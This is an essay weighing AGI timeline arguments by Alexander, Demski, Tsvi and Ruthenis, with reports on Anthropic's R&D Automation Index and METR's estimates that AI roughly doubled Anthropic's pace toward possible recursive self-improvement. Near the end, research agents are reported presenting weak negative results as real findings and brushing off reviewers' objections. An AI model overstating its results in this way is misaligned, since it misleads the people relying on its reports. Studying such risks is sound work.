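Knowing how to search for a route is different from knowing the route. Someone who knows the combination of a bicycle lock can open it at once, while someone who knows only that it has three dials can try all 1,000 combinations in about half an hour. Both can truthfully promise to open the lock today, but the second person's promise depends on there being only 1,000 combinations. With ten dials, the search could take over 600 years, because the person can't tell when a guess is nearly right. AI researchers get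 more feedback, since half of a good idea often improves results a little, but nobody knows how many possibilities they would have to try.

### When one method runs out

Scott Alexander defends the fallback position in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He supposes for the sake of argument that LLMs can never become AGI, and asks how different AGI would have to be. He thinks it will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Yann LeCun expects the first AGIs to come from deep learning without being LLMs, and Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander infers that even these sceptics are waiting for an advance about as big as the LLM, or at most as big as deep learning.

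To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance of a new advance within the next x years is:

chance = x / (x + T)

Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of another advance of that size within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as big as deep learning within about five years. People who expect LLMs to become AGI also think it will take roughly three to five years.

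But the same formula gives a 25 per cent chance that the next advance as big as the LLM will take more than 27 years. The rule also uses only the time elapsed. In 2018, a year after the Transformer, it would have given an 89 per cent chance of another advance of that size by 2026, but Alexander's list doesn't include one. He thinks the rule is too pessimistic, because the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast and AI itself may soon contribute.

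Alexander also argues that, in the past, new methods have let developers continue scaling after an older method stopped turning extra resources into results efficiently. LLMs still improve with scale, so companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had, before progress resumed from where it had stopped. It took five years to get from the Transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. A new method could use the enormous computers that companies already own.

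Developers added training on human preferences in 2022 and on checkable reasoning in 2024. Both helped a great deal, but developers applied them to Transformers already pretrained on text. These successes are good evidence that companies can find changes of the size that K requires, but much weaker evidence that they can quickly replace the Transformer or pretraining. Companies also haven't been through the kind of stall that Alexander describes. Larger pretraining runs were still improving models when reasoning models appeared, so his estimate of a few months of confusion is a guess.

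Some readers at Astral Codex Ten doubted that companies are holding back. One pointed out that they are racing each other to AGI, and that Ilya Sutskever's company is presumably looking for new methods. If the search is already intense, a stall would prompt less extra research than Alexander expects. Another reader gave a commercial reason why companies might neglect a promising method. They replace their models every few months, so a customer whose model had kept learning on the job would have to start again with each replacement.

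### Trying again after a failure

In the dialogue with Tsvi, Abram Demski also relies on the companies' ability to change course. OpenAI's release of o1 convinced Demski that the companies were willing to abandon a method when its returns diminished. Demski counts two such changes in four years and asks what the next four years might bring.

Mateusz, who attended a live debate between Demski and Tsvi, objected that it was like whack-a-mole, with Tsvi naming a shortcoming of LLMs, Demski suggesting a way around it, and Tsvi naming another. He argued that after several rounds, Demski should expect shortcomings that nobody has thought of yet, and should therefore want a systematic understanding of intelligence before predicting AGI soon.

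Demski replied that capability researchers play whack-a-mole with "infinite retries". If a training method fails, they lose some time and money and try another, so they can succeed without understanding every obstacle in advance. They may not even have to deal with every obstacle themselves, because AI systems that are good enough at programming and research could take over the work while still lacking some basic human abilities.

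How much retries help depends on whether the attempts are really different. Suppose each serious attempt to find the missing idea has a 5 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the idea lies outside anything these researchers would try, and that each attempt otherwise has a 10 per cent chance. A single attempt still has a 5 per cent chance, but 20 attempts have only a 44 per cent chance, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50. (These numbers are illustrative.)

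Tsvi gives this kind of reply. Researchers might keep fixing one failure after another and get systems that perform more and more tasks, without any of them becoming much more creative. An engineer can see that a model has failed a programming test and adjust the training, but it is harder to notice that a whole line of research is missing something while its scores are still rising.

Repeated attempts also cost money. Demski notes that if investors lost confidence, companies would have to rely on income from their existing products. They could still try new ideas, but could test fewer of them at full scale, where the Transformer's advantage was clearest.

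### Counting an idea before anyone has it

Some people argue that no idea is missing because researchers would probably find any that was. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls this an accounting mistake. Its author, Tsvi, more or less accepts that somebody will build AGI unless a strong obstacle stops everyone, and compares this to trusting a market to produce whatever is feasible.

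Even if researchers would soon find a missing idea, the path to AGI isn't known until they do. Similarly, a family with £150,000 that wants a £200,000 house might reasonably expect to save the rest, but it doesn't have enough yet. Alexander and Demski are both predicting how soon researchers would find something new, and people who cite the same prediction as proof that the path is known are mistaken.

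Tsvi also doubts the prediction. The researcher Carl Shulman noted that developers had been increasing computing power for AI about four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history. Shulman argued that they were therefore passing quickly through the range of amounts that AGI might need, so the chance of reaching AGI in any one year was unusually high. Tsvi accepts this logic only if developers are increasing everything AGI needs. Tsvi thinks AGI also needs original thinking about intelligence, and that the supply of such thinking has grown much less than the supply of chips.

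More researchers may not help much if the ideas have to come in order. For example, the Transformer, introduced in 2017, would have been hard to invent without attention, a technique for weighing different parts of a text that researchers introduced for translation in 2014. Extra people can shorten each step by searching in parallel, but they can't work on the last step before somebody has taken the first. In the dialogue, Tsvi adds that most researchers never have an idea of this kind, and that a lucky one has one in a lifetime, after a long struggle with the subject.

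Tsvi suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several randomly timed events to happen one after another. The table uses an assumed average of one idea every nine years, to match the time since the Transformer.

| Ideas still missing | Chance of finding all within ten years | Chance if research goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 31% | 65% |
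| 3 | 10% | 38% |
| 4 | 3% | 19% |

Alexander's optimism therefore depends heavily on his assumption that one advance would be enough. Tsvi expects that several will be needed, and gave AGI a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 10 to 15 years after the essay, with a median date of about 2075. Tsvi calls these figures guesses and admits to having almost no idea how much understanding is missing. Doubling the speed of research matters most if several ideas are missing.

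### Small steps and new designs

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, takes a position between theirs in *A Bear Case*. In early 2025 he expected none of the known ways of improving LLMs to lead to AGI, but thought that few major insights were missing. He guessed that AGI was roughly 5 to 15 years away. He thought the decisive change might be a slight alteration to LLMs or a completely different design, and that it might come from a leading company or an unknown start-up.

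Ruthenis doubts that developers can get from LLMs to AGI by making one small improvement after another. He argues that human invention usually works differently from evolution and from the training of neural networks. Evolution changes an organism's genes a little at a time, and every intermediate organism has to survive. Training similarly adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its loss. Both can eventually produce something very different from what they started with. But nobody arrived at the aeroplane by improving carriages, or at the nuclear bomb by adjusting the recipe for TNT. Cars replaced horses as the best way to travel, but engineers built them by combining other technologies, not by breeding better horses.

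If AGI follows this pattern, the successful design will come from a line of research that now looks unpromising. The billions that companies spend on improving LLMs would then help less in finding it than Demski and Alexander expect.

The history of AI suggests that ordinary research can produce large advances. Hobbyists made the training of a small language model about 15 times faster by combining about twenty improvements, none of them revolutionary. The Transformer was also less of a leap than it may seem, because it combined attention with other techniques that researchers had developed over several years. Its arrival produced no obvious jump in how well the best models predicted text.

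That last fact doesn't refute Ruthenis, since performance can improve smoothly while designs change abruptly. People began to buy cars when they became slightly more useful than horses for some journeys, so a chart of travelling speed might show no break where cars replaced horses. For the same reason, Alexander could be right that progress would resume at its old rate after a change of method, even if finding the new method required a leap.

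Some of Ruthenis's predictions have done badly. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, but on Epoch AI's index the two gains were about equal. He also doubted that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, and wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. The results of 2026 fall short of solving mathematics but come close enough to weaken his confidence that LLMs will remain tools.

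### How much AI research do AI systems do?

A missing idea might come sooner if AI systems did much of the research. Demski expects them to take over the laborious parts, which would give people more time to think creatively and let them try new methods more quickly. Tsvi agrees that this could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but thinks it unlikely to more than double its speed. Tsvi adds that working three times faster makes little difference if companies are working on the wrong thing.

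IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of the company's research that AI does. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Its model Claude studied how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy rated each type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from below 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

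This is a large change in six months, even if Claude's ratings of Claude are somewhat generous. But the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 per cent that Claude led took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The index also covers whatever Anthropic's researchers were doing in July, from fixing code to planning experiments, so a high score could mean that Claude was inventing new methods or running the old ones very efficiently.

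Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, according to gentic.news. By October, the figure in informal polls was about 12 times for the newest internal model. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

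Counting code avoids some of this. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR that some colleagues disagree with, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. In one standard economic model, for example, if coding is a third of the job, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If agents write three lines where a person wrote one, the real increase is much smaller.

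### Has progress become faster?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's results. The company has set itself a warning line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and in its August risk report it said that it didn't believe its models had reached this line. It then gave METR's researchers 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

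METR reached a different conclusion in November. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

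METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think these could account for how long it had lasted. Its best guess is that the use of AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On the simplest reading of these figures, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

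Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of unreleased models.

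According to Infobae, METR also acknowledges that its estimate may be too high, because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow and because the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify. The finding therefore covers only improvement at well-specified tasks.

Better models speed up research, but each further improvement may take more research than the last, and the acceleration can sustain itself only if the first effect is larger. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement makes research 50 per cent faster but the next one needs 20 per cent more work. The next two would then take 9.6 and 7.7 months. If each improvement instead made research 20 per cent faster and the next one needed 50 per cent more work, they would take 15 and 19 months, and progress would slow down despite the help from AI. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in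 the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had no confidence in the conclusion.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration would bring a missing idea closer only to the extent that engineering delays it. Suppose a new method would take eight years of building and testing and two years of working out what to build. If AI makes the building and testing ten times faster, the method arrives in 2.8 years instead of ten. If the thinking takes eight years and the building and testing two, it arrives in 8.2. Demski's expectations fit the first case better, and Tsvi's fit the second. We can't tell from METR's figures which is right, because they measure how quickly scores rise, not how the time behind a major discovery is divided between thinking and building.

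METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish, who says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, also reports that METR thinks the pace could increase further by default.

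### Research questions without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the part of research that these measures mostly miss. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional computing for experiments and full web access. It couldn't look up the answer, because nobody had published it. The papers' authors then marked the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

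The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents mostly lacked judgment, not originality. One agent's paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest mark on any of the four detailed criteria. But the agents tested reasonable hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. They had also spent less than half of their credit for using the model.

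The agents were especially poor at starting again, an ability that Demski's argument about retries depends on. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and identified many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents added caveats and carried on. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own harness, they saw nearly all the same failures.

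Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. More capable models have also come out since. But the experiment tests whether an agent can make real progress on an open question, which Anthropic's index and METR's estimate don't measure. Even if an agent passed, that would not show that AI could supply a major missing idea, since very few conference papers contain one.

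Models' research judgment may nonetheless be improving. In a test by Anthropic, described by gentic.news, models and people chose the next step in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the human one 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Of the company's figures, these are the most relevant to the search for new methods, but they concern steps within projects that people had already chosen. Anthropic still considered people better at deciding which problems matter and when an approach has reached a dead end.

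AI systems have already found some new methods in areas where a program can score the attempts. Kirgis and colleagues list AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose changes to algorithms and keeps the ones that score best, and agents that beat a human record for training a small language model quickly. These are improvements to known methods on measures specified beforehand, but researchers can also recognise a new idea by such measures. They recognised the Transformer's value from its scores on ordinary translation tests, and a program could have scored it too if a search had reached it.

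Researchers could adapt Demis Hassabis's general relativity test by training a model only on text from before 2017, giving it translation tests and the computing power of that time, and seeing whether it invents something like the Transformer. If it did, Demski's and Alexander's position would be much stronger. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained only on older text might be worse at research than the models companies use today.
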